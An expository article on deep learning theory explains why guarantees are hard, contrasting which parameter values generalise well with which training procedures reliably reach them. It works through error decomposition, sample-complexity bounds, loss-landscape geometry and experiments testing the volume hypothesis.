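# Why guarantees about learning systems are hard: knowing which solutions are good and knowing which algorithms reach them

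## What has to be shown to guarantee a learning system?

Machine learning means making a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. In deep learning, the branch behind today's image classifiers and language models, the program is a neural network, a formula that passes its input through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear steps. The formula has adjustable numbers, from a handful to many billions, and training is an automatic search for their values. A guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the trained network will behave acceptably.

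A proof that a learning system will behave acceptably draws on knowledge of which parameter values make it do so and which training methods, run in which way, reach those values. Knowing the first doesn't tell us the second. Seeing why takes a few definitions and some care about what each theorem proves.

### Networks, losses and training runs

We write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of the network's weights and biases. We call these numbers, which training adjusts, the "parameters". We call what the engineer fixes before training starts the "settings": the learning rate, the batch size, the scale of the starting values, the number of steps, the optimiser, the width and the depth. Practitioners call the settings hyperparameters, which is easy to confuse with parameters. A choice of value for every parameter is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension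 per parameter.

The training data S are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of inputs and correct outputs, independent draws from some source. A loss function ℓ scores one prediction, with zero for a perfect one. Two averages of it matter:

- the training loss, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), taken over the data in hand;
- the error on new inputs, R(θ), which is the expected loss on a fresh pair from the same source.

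Textbooks call L the empirical risk and R the expected risk. We can compute L from the data, but we can only estimate R, because we have only samples from the source. Generalisation is performance on new inputs from the same source, so a network generalises well when R is small.

Gradient descent lowers the loss L in repeated small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the opposite way by replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which often takes far less computation than using all n. A random-number generator makes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, and a number called the seed fixes those choices.

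Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a neural network's architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training. The obstacle, they argue, is that these parts interact in a nonlinear, high-dimensional process that depends on the settings in subtle ways. So the lack of a guarantee does not come from a lack of access, even though people often describe networks as black boxes.

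### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The fitting set contains all parameters that do well enough on the training data, Fit(S) = {θ : L(θ) ≤ τ}, where the threshold τ is zero or a small stated number. The good set contains all parameters whose behaviour is acceptable on the inputs that matter. In the simplest case, that means low error on new inputs from the same source, Good = {θ : R(θ) ≤ ε}.

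Which solutions are good depends on "the inputs that matter". Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the correct output is always x₁. If x₂ equals x₁ in every training example, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly, and they are also perfect on new inputs from the same source. But if x₂ can differ from x₁ after deployment, only w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 is right. The training data and the set of weights that fit them are the same as before, but the set of good weights has shrunk from a line to a point because the model must now be correct on more inputs.

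A training procedure is an algorithm together with its settings λ. Seen from outside it is a map, A(S, r), that takes data S and a seed r and returns parameters θ̂. With these symbols one can write down four different claims:

1. A good solution exists: Good is not empty.
2. Every fitting solution is good: Fit(S) lies inside Good.
3. This procedure reaches a good solution reliably under these settings: the probability that A(S, r) lies in Good, over the draw of data and seed, is at least 1 − δ.
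4. This particular trained network is good: the θ̂ on the engineer's disk lies in Good.

A setting is reliable if the third claim holds for it with a stated δ. A proof that a setting is reliable would give people most of what they want from a guarantee about training.

Existence is the easiest of the four claims to prove. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, recall that a network of size on the order of T² can express any yes-or-no function that a computer can evaluate in time T. If the function is known, an engineer can write the right weights in by hand. A good solution then exists and the engineer has it, so the first and fourth claims are true without any training. But this doesn't show whether gradient descent, started from random weights and shown examples, would have found those weights.

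A lucky run is a more familiar example of how the fourth claim differs from the third. Suppose that under some settings one seed in fifty leads to a good network. An engineer who trains, tests on fresh data, and starts again after each failure will eventually get a network that passes, and the test is valid evidence about that network. The training procedure still fails forty-nine times in fifty. This may not matter if the engineer ships that one network and never trains again, but it matters a great deal if the plan is to retrain every month or to use the same recipe on a larger model that is harder to test. Even a reliable procedure doesn't guarantee that a particular run will succeed. With δ = 0.01, about one run in a hundred may end badly, and the theorem doesn't identify which.

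The smallest example that resembles a deep network is f(x) = a·b·x, which has two weights, a and b. Let the target be f(x) = x. This is the simplest case of what Simon and colleagues describe as a deep linear network, which has the nonlinear steps removed, so that the output is linear in x but not in the parameters. A single training example, x = 1 with y = 1, determines the function. With squared error, the training loss is (ab − 1)², so the fitting set is the curve ab = 1. It has two branches, one through (1, 1) and (2, ½) and the other through (−1, −1). Every point on the curve gives the correct output for every input, so the first two claims hold in their strongest form.

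Yet the equation ab = 1 contains no learning rate, starting point or number of steps. It describes the points where training could successfully stop, but not whether training reaches any of them. A run that starts at a = b = 0, for instance, never moves, because both slopes are zero there. It can also matter which point a run ends at. If someone later rounds the weights to two decimals to save memory, (1, 1) is unchanged, while (1000, 0.001) becomes (1000, 0) and the network outputs zero for every input. If a good solution must also work after rounding, part of the curve is bad, and the second claim is false for a network with two weights.

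### Splitting the error into three parts

Learning theory has a standard account of where error comes from, and it lines up with the claims fairly well, though not perfectly. The version with three parts goes back to 2007, when Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a term for imperfect training to an older split into two. Let R₀ be the error of the best conceivable predictor. Let θ_c be the best parameters that the chosen network has for the source, θ_S the parameters with the lowest training loss, and θ̂ the parameters that training returns. Then

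R(θ̂) − R₀ = [R(θ_c) − R₀] + [R(θ_S) − R(θ_c)] + [R(θ̂) − R(θ_S)].

Neighbouring terms cancel, so the decomposition assumes nothing about networks except that the four quantities exist. The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to this family of functions. The second is the estimation error, which comes from seeing n examples instead of the whole source. The third is the optimisation error, which comes from the search stopping somewhere other than the minimum. Bottou and Bousquet average each bracket over the draw of the training set. Liang labels the three errors representation, generalisation and optimisation in his lecture slides, *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning*.

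The first claim, that the class contains a good solution, means that the approximation error is small. A bound on the estimation error usually supports the second claim, that any solution that fits the data is good. The third claim, that training reaches a solution that fits, concerns the optimisation error. A reliable setting needs all three errors to be small at once, for the same network and the same data. The fourth claim is about the total on the left-hand side for one θ̂, and we can estimate R(θ̂) from fresh examples without separating the three errors.

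There is a wrinkle, and for deep networks it is the important part. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that the minimiser of the training loss is unique. For ab = 1 there are infinitely many minimisers, and in a large network they can compute different functions, so "the" estimation error depends on which one a person has in mind. A common remedy is to cover the worst case. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, define the statistical error as the largest gap between L and R anywhere in the class, and the optimisation error as the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. The total excess is then at most

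approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error.

The factor of two arises because the argument switches between L and R twice, first from the trained network's true error to its training loss, and then from the comparison network's training loss to its true error.

Suppose that training reaches zero loss, as it often does for large networks. The optimisation error in this sense is then zero. The sum does not depend on which of the many fitting solutions training reached, because the statistical term covers the worst member of the class, including members that training would never reach. This approach is safe but can be far too pessimistic. Liang's slides describe a well-known experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers replaced the labels of training images with random ones and then trained standard networks in the usual way. Training still drove the loss to zero. Those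 networks had memorised the data and learned nothing that could carry over to new images, so for this class of networks a perfect fit alone is not evidence that a solution is good. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the object of deep learning theory as a coupled system of representation, training dynamics and statistical selection, whereas classical theory studies a class of functions alone.

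Much of the theory leaves the algorithm out. In the review by Jiao and colleagues, two of the three analytical chapters assume that the optimisation error is zero. The third analyses a form of gradient descent that keeps the parameters within set limits, on a special architecture made of parallel subnetworks. Abbe and Sandon consider the approximation and estimation errors of networks favourable. They see optimisation as the main challenge because finding the parameters with the lowest training loss is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

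### A finite class and a perfect solver

In one classical setting, there is no gap between knowing which solutions are good and knowing which algorithms reach them. Let the class H contain finitely many candidate solutions, or hypotheses, and suppose at least one of them is right on every input from the source. Each wrong answer counts as one error, so R is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input.

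Take one bad hypothesis, with R greater than ε. It answers a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits all n independent examples is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any bad hypothesis fits the data is below |H|·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

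n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, the second claim holds, because with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, every hypothesis that fits is good. If the solver always returns a fitting hypothesis, the third claim follows, whatever the solver's seed or route. The fourth needs little extra work, subject to the same δ, since anyone can check that the returned hypothesis fits.

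The first results are encouraging. For a single hypothesis chosen before anyone sees the data, ln|H| is zero, and with ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives about 460 examples. This is the number needed to test one finished network on fresh data. If the hypotheses are instead networks with twenty binary weights, each +1 or −1, there are 2²⁰ of them, about a million, and the requirement rises to about 1,850. Choosing among a million candidates after looking at the data takes only about four times as many examples, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of the class's size.

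For networks, even the logarithm of the class size is large. Each binary weight doubles the class, which adds ln 2/0.01, or about 69, to the number of examples needed. A network with 75,958 binary weights, tiny by current standards, needs about 5.3 million examples. MNIST, the usual test bed for such a network, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. With n = 60,000, the formula guarantees only that the error ε is at most 88 per cent, just below the 90 per cent expected from guessing among the ten digits at random.

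*Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) describes a much larger network of this type for the same images, with three hidden layers of 4,096 units. Its connections add up to nearly 37 million weights, so the formula requires about 2.6 billion examples. More careful counting does not lower this requirement much. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) applies the classical bound to networks with binary weights and again gets a sample size on the order of the number of weights, plus a term for the number of neurons.

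Guarantees for finite classes apply to every network on a real computer, because the machine stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a sufficient number of examples that scales as M·log Q for M parameters with Q possible values each. For 32-bit numbers and ε = 0.01, this is roughly 2,200 examples per parameter. Large networks usually have more parameters than examples, so we can't use the formula to certify the trained network by certifying every network that fits the data. This doesn't show that 60,000 images are too few to learn digits, because the sufficient number can be many times larger than the number needed.

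The assumption of a perfect solver is as questionable as the sample size. In principle, such a solver exists for any finite class, because it can try every member. But a class with 2 to the power 75,958 members is far too large to search this way, since that number has 22,866 digits. Buzaglo and colleagues analyse a random variant called Guess and Check, which draws parameters at random until a draw fits the training data. It therefore has no optimisation error and no learning rate to set, but they note that experiments with it become impossible once the training set exceeds a few dozen examples.

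### Why convex problems close the gap from the other side

Convexity removes the need for exhaustive search. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum. The classic examples are models that are linear in their parameters and have a convex loss, such as least-squares regression.

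Bottou and Bousquet give the rates for this setting. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the training loss at its minimum, with the smallest assumed positive. If the learning rate is the reciprocal of the largest curvature, gradient descent comes within ρ of the lowest training loss after a number of steps proportional to κ·ln(1/ρ). With κ = 100 and ρ = 10⁻⁶, that is on the order of 1,400 steps. The starting point affects the exact number of steps but not the minimum it reaches. For SGD, the number of steps is proportional to κ²/ρ, which is much worse, and the leading term doesn't depend on the starting point or the size of the training set.

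The seed and the starting scale, which make a deep network hard to reason about, therefore don't affect where training ends here. The learning rate still matters, but a safe value is known. For a linear model with d parameters and bounded inputs, Bottou and Bousquet combine this with a bound over the whole class and find that estimation and optimisation error together are at most a constant times ρ + √(d/n). An engineer can reduce ρ with more steps and √(d/n) with more examples. Simon and colleagues have results of this type in mind when they credit classical theory with clean end-to-end guarantees for simple systems.

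Gradient descent is guaranteed only to find the best linear model, which may not be a good one. Even for linear models, the goal is low error on new inputs, which is not quite the same as minimising the training loss. In the same analysis, SGD is among the worst of four gradient methods at minimising the training loss but among the best at reaching a low error on new inputs within a fixed computing time, because it uses that time to process more examples rather than to minimise the loss more precisely than the data can justify.

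A small change to a model can remove convexity and the guarantees that come with it, as the two-weight network shows. Its loss (ab − 1)² is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but equals 1 at the point halfway between them, so it is not convex. Replacing the product ab with a single weight c gives the model f(x) = c·x, which computes exactly the same functions but has a convex loss, (c − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.25, each step of gradient descent halves the distance between c and 1 from any starting point, so twenty steps shrink it by a factor of about a million. This one-line proof does not carry over to a and b, even though the functions, the data and the loss on each prediction are the same.

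## What does the set of fitting parameters look like, and how much of it is good?

For the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x, the fitting set is the curve ab = 1, and every point on it computes the right function. A large network usually has infinitely many fitting parameters too, but some give wrong answers on new inputs. If the bad ones made up a tiny fraction of the fitting set, almost any algorithm that reached the set would end at a good point, and the choice of algorithm would matter much less. Researchers disagree about how large that fraction is and how to measure it.

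### Symmetries, dimension and paths

Different parameters often compute the same function. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of h units, each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two units, along with their weights and biases, leaves the network's output unchanged. If the units all differ, reordering them gives h! parameter settings that compute the same function, which is 3,628,800 for ten units and about 10¹⁵⁸ for a hundred.

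With ReLU, a unit can also be rescaled without changing the network's output, by multiplying its bias and incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. Each unit has its own c, so every ordering of the units belongs to a continuous family with h dimensions. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, ½) on the curve ab = 1 is one such rescaling. Because these copies agree on every input, seen or unseen, they are all good or all bad, unless something like rounding affects them differently.

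Symmetry accounts for only part of the fitting set. Suppose a network with N parameters and one output must fit n examples exactly. Each example gives one equation, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ. One equation normally removes one dimension, as ab = 1 cuts the plane down to a curve, so n equations should remove n. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves this count for networks with a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step). If N is larger than n, the fitting set is "generically" either empty or a smooth surface of dimension N − n. With k outputs, the dimension is N − kn. If a network with a million parameters and ten outputs can fit 60,000 images exactly, its fitting set therefore generically has 400,000 dimensions.

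"Generically" here means "possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels". The two-weight network shows why a change may be necessary. If its label is 0 instead of 1, the fitting set is ab = 0, two lines that cross at the origin, so the set is not smooth there. Changing the label to 0.001 gives two separate smooth curves. Cooper uses Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth functions, to show that some arbitrarily small change to the labels always makes the fitting set smooth.

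The theorem does not establish whether a fitting solution exists. For a suitable smooth activation, Cooper constructs one whenever the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) suggests that far narrower networks would also work. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the theorem does not cover it directly. More important for guarantees, the dimension N − n is the same whether the labels are correct or random, so it does not show which solutions are good.

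A fitting set can also consist of separate pieces. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross a point where a or b is zero, and there the loss (ab − 1)² equals 1. Adding a second hidden unit removes this barrier. In the network f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)·x, the first unit can start at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0). The first unit can then shrink to (0, 0) while a₂b₂ rises from 0 to 1, and afterwards grow towards (−1, −1) while the second unit shrinks. The loss stays at zero throughout if the two products always sum to 1.

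In larger networks, researchers look for such paths numerically, under the name "mode connectivity". *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) describes methods for constructing curves or low-dimensional families that join several high-performing solutions. But low training loss along a path doesn't guarantee low error on new inputs. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give the example of grokking, where a network starts to do well on new inputs long after it has fitted its training data. During that delay, the training loss stays low while the test loss changes dramatically.

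### How volume shrinks near a solution

A surface of dimension N − n has no volume in N-dimensional space, just as a curve has no area. To compare parts of the fitting set by volume, we have to allow a small loss ε and measure the region where L(θ) ≤ ε. Near a given solution, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter values can compute the same function.

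For the curve ab = 1 we can find λ by hand. The condition (ab − 1)² ≤ ε means that ab lies within √ε of 1, so the region is a strip along the curve with width proportional to √ε. So λ = ½, and making ε a hundred times smaller makes the area ten times smaller. At an isolated minimum where the loss curves upward in all N directions, the region is a small ellipsoid with every axis proportional to √ε, so λ = N/2. On Cooper's smooth surface the loss curves upward in only n directions, so λ = n/2 however many parameters the network has.

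Degenerate points can have a smaller λ, and hence more volume around them. The model f(x) = w²·x with target zero has loss w⁴ at x = 1, so the region is |w| ≤ ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. With ε = 10⁻⁸, this region extends to |w| = 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the loss w². The crossing lines ab = 0 still have λ = ½, but the volume around them has an extra logarithmic factor. Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the region's area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). This is why the definition holds only "up to logarithms".

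If we draw parameters at random from the region with loss below ε, the draws concentrate near the points with the smallest λ as ε shrinks. At a fixed ε, constant factors also matter. The exponent is ½ everywhere on ab = 1, but the strip is about 700 times thinner near (1000, 0.001) than near (1, 1), even though both points compute the same function. Local volume is therefore not a measure of how well a solution behaves.

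### Solutions that fit the data and fail on new inputs

When Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers trained standard networks on randomly relabelled images, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) adds that this took about as long as fitting the correct labels. The experiment suggests how to make a bad member of the fitting set for correctly labelled data, although its own networks are not examples, because they fit different labels. A large network trained on the correct data plus many extra images with wrong labels fits the correct data but also memorises mistakes on similar images.

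Liu and co-authors found a way to make ordinary training on correct labels reach bad solutions. They used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. After training a network to fit these copies, they used its final weights as the starting point for training on the real images with their real labels.

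Plain SGD reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images from both an ordinary random start and a start prepared with random labels. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, test accuracy averaged over five seeds was 84.8 per cent from the ordinary start and 56.0 per cent from the prepared one. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, the prepared start lowered test accuracy by as much as 40 percentage points for some networks. The ResNet18 weight vector moved about 0.95 times its final size from the ordinary start, but only 0.2 times its final size from the prepared one. From the prepared start, SGD apparently stopped at a nearby solution that fitted the training images but did worse on the test images.

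In the same experiment, simple changes to the training settings reduced the damage. A penalty on large weights raised the accuracy from the prepared start to 83.2 per cent, and momentum, which makes each step depend partly on earlier steps, raised it to 89.0. Combining the weight penalty with random crops and flips of the training images nearly erased the difference, giving 94.2 per cent from the prepared start and 94.7 from the ordinary one. Nobody prepares a network this way in practice. The experiment proves that bad solutions exist and that SGD can reach them, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

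### The volume hypothesis and Guess and Check

In 2023, Chiang and co-workers proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the parameters that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't. If they are right, networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, and only secondarily because of gradient descent's implicit bias, its tendency to end at some fitting solutions rather than others.

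The rescaling symmetry often gives the region of low loss infinite volume, as Fan and co-authors note. For example, the thin strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1 has infinite area because it runs along the axes forever. Researchers therefore fix a prior, a probability distribution from which they draw parameters, such as a uniform distribution over a box or a bell curve around zero. The "volume" of a set of fitting parameters then means the probability that a draw from the prior lands in the set, given that the draw fits.

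Guess and Check, which keeps drawing from the prior until a draw fits the training data, samples from exactly this distribution. It makes no use of gradients, so if it generalises as well as SGD does, gradients can't be the explanation. A short argument shows when it generalises. Let p be the chance that one draw computes the target function, meaning that it gives the correct output on every input. Such a draw fits any correctly labelled training set, so a draw fits with probability at least p. A bad network, with error above ε, fits n random examples with probability below e^(−εn). Among the draws that fit, the expected share of bad ones is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p. Setting this equal to δ gives

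n = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

This is the formula for a finite class with ln|H| replaced by −ln p. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces the argument to Buzaglo and co-authors and to earlier work by Berchenko, and interprets 1/p as the effective size of the class. The bound requires only that bad networks be rare among the fitting draws, so Guess and Check can be reliable even when the fitting set contains terrible solutions.

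Whether most of the parameters that fit the data are good can depend on the number of examples. Suppose, as an invented case, that one draw in 10²⁰ computes the target and every other draw errs on 30 per cent of inputs. After 100 examples, a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the bad draws still fit, so they outnumber the good ones by roughly 30,000 to 1. After 200 examples, only about 10⁻³¹ still fit, and the good ones outnumber them by almost a hundred billion to one. The two groups are about equal at around 130 examples. Two experimenters using the same network and task would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the volume hypothesis if one used 30 examples and the other 600.

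In a large network, p can be much larger than the number of weights suggests, because many settings of the weights make the network compute the same function as a smaller one. Take a network with 10 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no biases, so that it has 11,000 weights, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. Suppose five hidden units are enough to compute the target. Then the full network computes it whenever the 55 weights of five units are set correctly and the outgoing weights of the other 995 units are zero. The remaining 9,950 weights can take any of the three values. So p is at least 3 to the power −1,050, and with ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives about 116,000 examples. Using the total number of networks in the class instead would raise this to 1.2 million.

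Buzaglo and co-authors proved bounds of this kind for weights that take finitely many values. Their argument fails for continuous weights because a random draw has zero probability of matching any exact value. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) repairs it by showing that the hidden copy of the smaller network still works, to within a chosen tolerance, when all its weights shift slightly. The paper assumes that a network of width w and depth d would explain the data, and draws a ReLU network of width W and depth D uniformly from those that fit the n training examples. The probability that the drawn network misses the target by more than the tolerance is then at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and constants. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the drawn network has about 10 million weights.

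This guarantee covers deep networks that fit their data perfectly, but only for a procedure that nobody can run at scale. It also weakens as the network gets wider. Madhow and Wang extend it to data in which an adversary has corrupted some labels, but their bound is roughly the width times the fraction of labels corrupted. For a network 1,000 units wide, one wrong label in a thousand is enough to make the bound useless.

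### What random draws achieve in experiments

Chiang and colleagues ran Guess and Check on small image tasks and compared the results with those of SGD. They grouped networks by normalised training loss and found that, within a group, randomly drawn and trained networks had similar test errors. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similarity to a badly chosen setting for SGD.

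In one of their experiments, the training set was 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. They used SGD and random draws to collect 2,000 small convolutional networks each, all of which classified the 16 images correctly. Even a set this small is hard for random draws, since guessing between two labels gets all 16 right about once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 right about once in 4.3 billion. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang's group had used, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent on test images, against 82.8 per cent for random draws. With the standard Kaiming start, which uses smaller weights in wider layers, SGD's average rose to 96.3 per cent. The average for random draws hardly changed, because rescaling a whole layer of a ReLU network does not alter its classifications.

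Peleg and Hein attribute the difference to large starting weights, which produce large outputs and so make the loss tiny as soon as the classifications are right. The gradients then become tiny too, and SGD practically stops while the boundary between the classes still runs close to some training images. In effect, Chiang's group had compared random draws with a version of SGD that stopped too early. Making the networks wider improved SGD and left random draws mostly unaffected, so Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Making them deeper hurt both methods about equally.

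All of this concerns tiny training sets, where the invented example above also suggests that random draws will do badly. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, instead proved results for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. The task is to recover a hidden low-rank matrix, one that a few rows and columns determine, from fewer measurements than it has entries. The learner represents its answer as a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear step between them. The width is the inner dimension of the product, and the depth is the number of matrices.

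As the width grows, Guess and Check provably becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. The proof covers linear networks and activations such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. In a product of very wide random matrices, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Suppose 15 independent measurements of a 5 × 5 matrix fix 15 combinations of its 25 entries. If the entries are independent in this way, the measurements carry no information about the remaining 10 combinations. The choice of algorithm provably matters in the linear case with two layers, because an existing theorem shows that gradient descent with small starting weights recovers the hidden matrix there, given suitable measurements.

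Increasing depth has the opposite effect. For a linear network and a hidden matrix of rank one, Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of a bad result from Guess and Check falls in proportion to 1/depth. A product of many random matrices is very close to rank one after normalisation, so a deep network with random parameters already has nearly the right structure. Both theorems have unspecified constants, and they use slightly different priors. The width theorem also fixes the training-loss threshold in advance, so Guess and Check might still succeed with a stricter threshold at each width. The width theorem does not conflict with Madhow and Wang's guarantee, which is for ReLU networks and becomes vacuous if the width grows while the data stay fixed.

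Physicists can estimate volumes too small to find by random sampling, and their first results favoured the volume hypothesis. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) used networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units to separate two interleaved spirals, with 40 training points. Test accuracy averaged over all parameters with a given training loss was 83 to 87 per cent, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for networks trained to the same loss. Yang and co-workers (2026) applied a related method to larger training sets. According to Pakman and co-authors, the most common test performance among networks with low training loss often matched or beat that of carefully tuned SGD, although in one example this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

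Volume may also matter for properties other than test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled according to volume with networks trained with AdamW, a widely used relative of SGD, on modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). Both kinds generalised well at first, so ordinary test accuracy would not have distinguished them. After memorising some new, noisy data, the networks sampled according to volume kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75 per cent.

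### Counting networks with the density of states

Pakman and co-authors noticed that the negative results came from very small training sets and the positive ones from larger sets, and they measured the sizes in between. Their networks have binary weights, so volume is a count of weight settings. For a fixed training and test set, they estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Physicists call such a count a density of states.

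Counting every setting of the weights directly would take too long. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, calculate that even 100 binary weights have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and that visiting one every nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. The Wang–Landau algorithm uses a random walk instead. At each step it flips a few weights and computes the new accuracies, A′ and Q′. It accepts the move with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds one, using its current estimates of g. It then multiplies the estimate of g at the walk's current accuracies by a factor f greater than one, which makes the walk less likely to return to them. Once the walk has visited all the accuracies about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and starts a new round with smaller corrections, repeating this until the estimates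 settle.

The walk spends as much time in rare regions as in common ones, so it can compare counts that differ by huge factors. It is still slow, and the longest run, with 600 training images, took 645 hours on several graphics processors. The table gives results for the base model, a small convolutional network with 75,958 weights, on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. "Random draw" is the test accuracy that most perfectly fitting networks have, and Guess and Check would almost certainly reach that accuracy. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the random draw's error rate divided by that of gradient descent.

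| Data | Training images | Random draw | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

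From the shrinking gaps, Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. This fits the −ln p argument and would reconcile the earlier experiments. The pattern is less clear in the error rates, because a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. On MNIST, random draws made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST it shrank. For a deeper network on MNIST, even the gap in percentage points grew, from 8.3 at 300 images to 12.6 at 600, although the results of gradient descent varied a lot between runs.

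The experiment is the best direct count so far, but it is very different from ordinary practice. It uses binary weights, while most trained networks have continuous ones, and training binary weights requires a modified form of gradient descent. It also uses only 600 images, which is 1 per cent of the MNIST training set. The comparison uses one learning rate, and Peleg and Hein's result shows how much a single setting can change such a comparison.

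The studies also disagree about how network size affects the accuracy of a random draw from the fitting set. Greater width raised accuracy by about two points in most of Pakman's MNIST and Fashion-MNIST comparisons, had little effect in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and lowered it in Zhang's spirals and in the matrix factorisation theorem. Greater depth helped on the spirals and in the theorem, hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and gave mixed results in Pakman's. Nobody can yet tell from an architecture alone how much of its fitting set is good.

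Fan and co-authors instead measured the region around individual trained networks. From each network they moved in 500 random directions until the training loss rose above a threshold, usually 0.1, and computed a volume from the distances. Networks trained with additional mislabelled images had smaller volumes than networks trained normally, even when those images added only about 3 per cent to the training set. This supports the idea that bad solutions are hard to find because their volumes are small.

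Their other comparison suggests the opposite. They trained networks on all of MNIST and on small fractions of it, and measured every volume using the loss on the small fraction alone. The networks trained on all the data also fitted the small fraction and generalised far better, yet their volumes were much smaller than those of the networks trained on the fraction. More data shrank almost all the regions, but it shrank the large, poorly generalising ones faster. These volumes are rough, since the method misses any part of a region that a straight line from the centre cannot reach without leaving the region. Many small regions could also have more total volume than a single large one.

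### A volume of good parameters depends on the inputs that matter

The fitting set depends on the network, the training data and the threshold, but the good set also depends on the unseen inputs, so we can't say how much of the fitting set is good until we specify which inputs matter. For the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the good set shrank from the whole line w₁ + w₂ = 1 to a single point once x₂ could differ from x₁. A point has no length, so the good fraction of the fitting set dropped from one to zero.

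Pakman and co-authors raise this objection to the hypothesis they test, writing that volume as a basic explanation of generalisation is "either tautological or ill-defined".

The choice of prior adds a further difficulty. The models c·x and a·b·x can compute the same functions, but drawing their weights at random produces those functions at different rates. If we draw c uniformly between −1 and 1, it lies within 0.1 of zero 10 per cent of the time. If we draw a and b in the same way, their product lies in that range 33 per cent of the time. Counting arguments about which goals an AI system will acquire in training also require choosing a measure.

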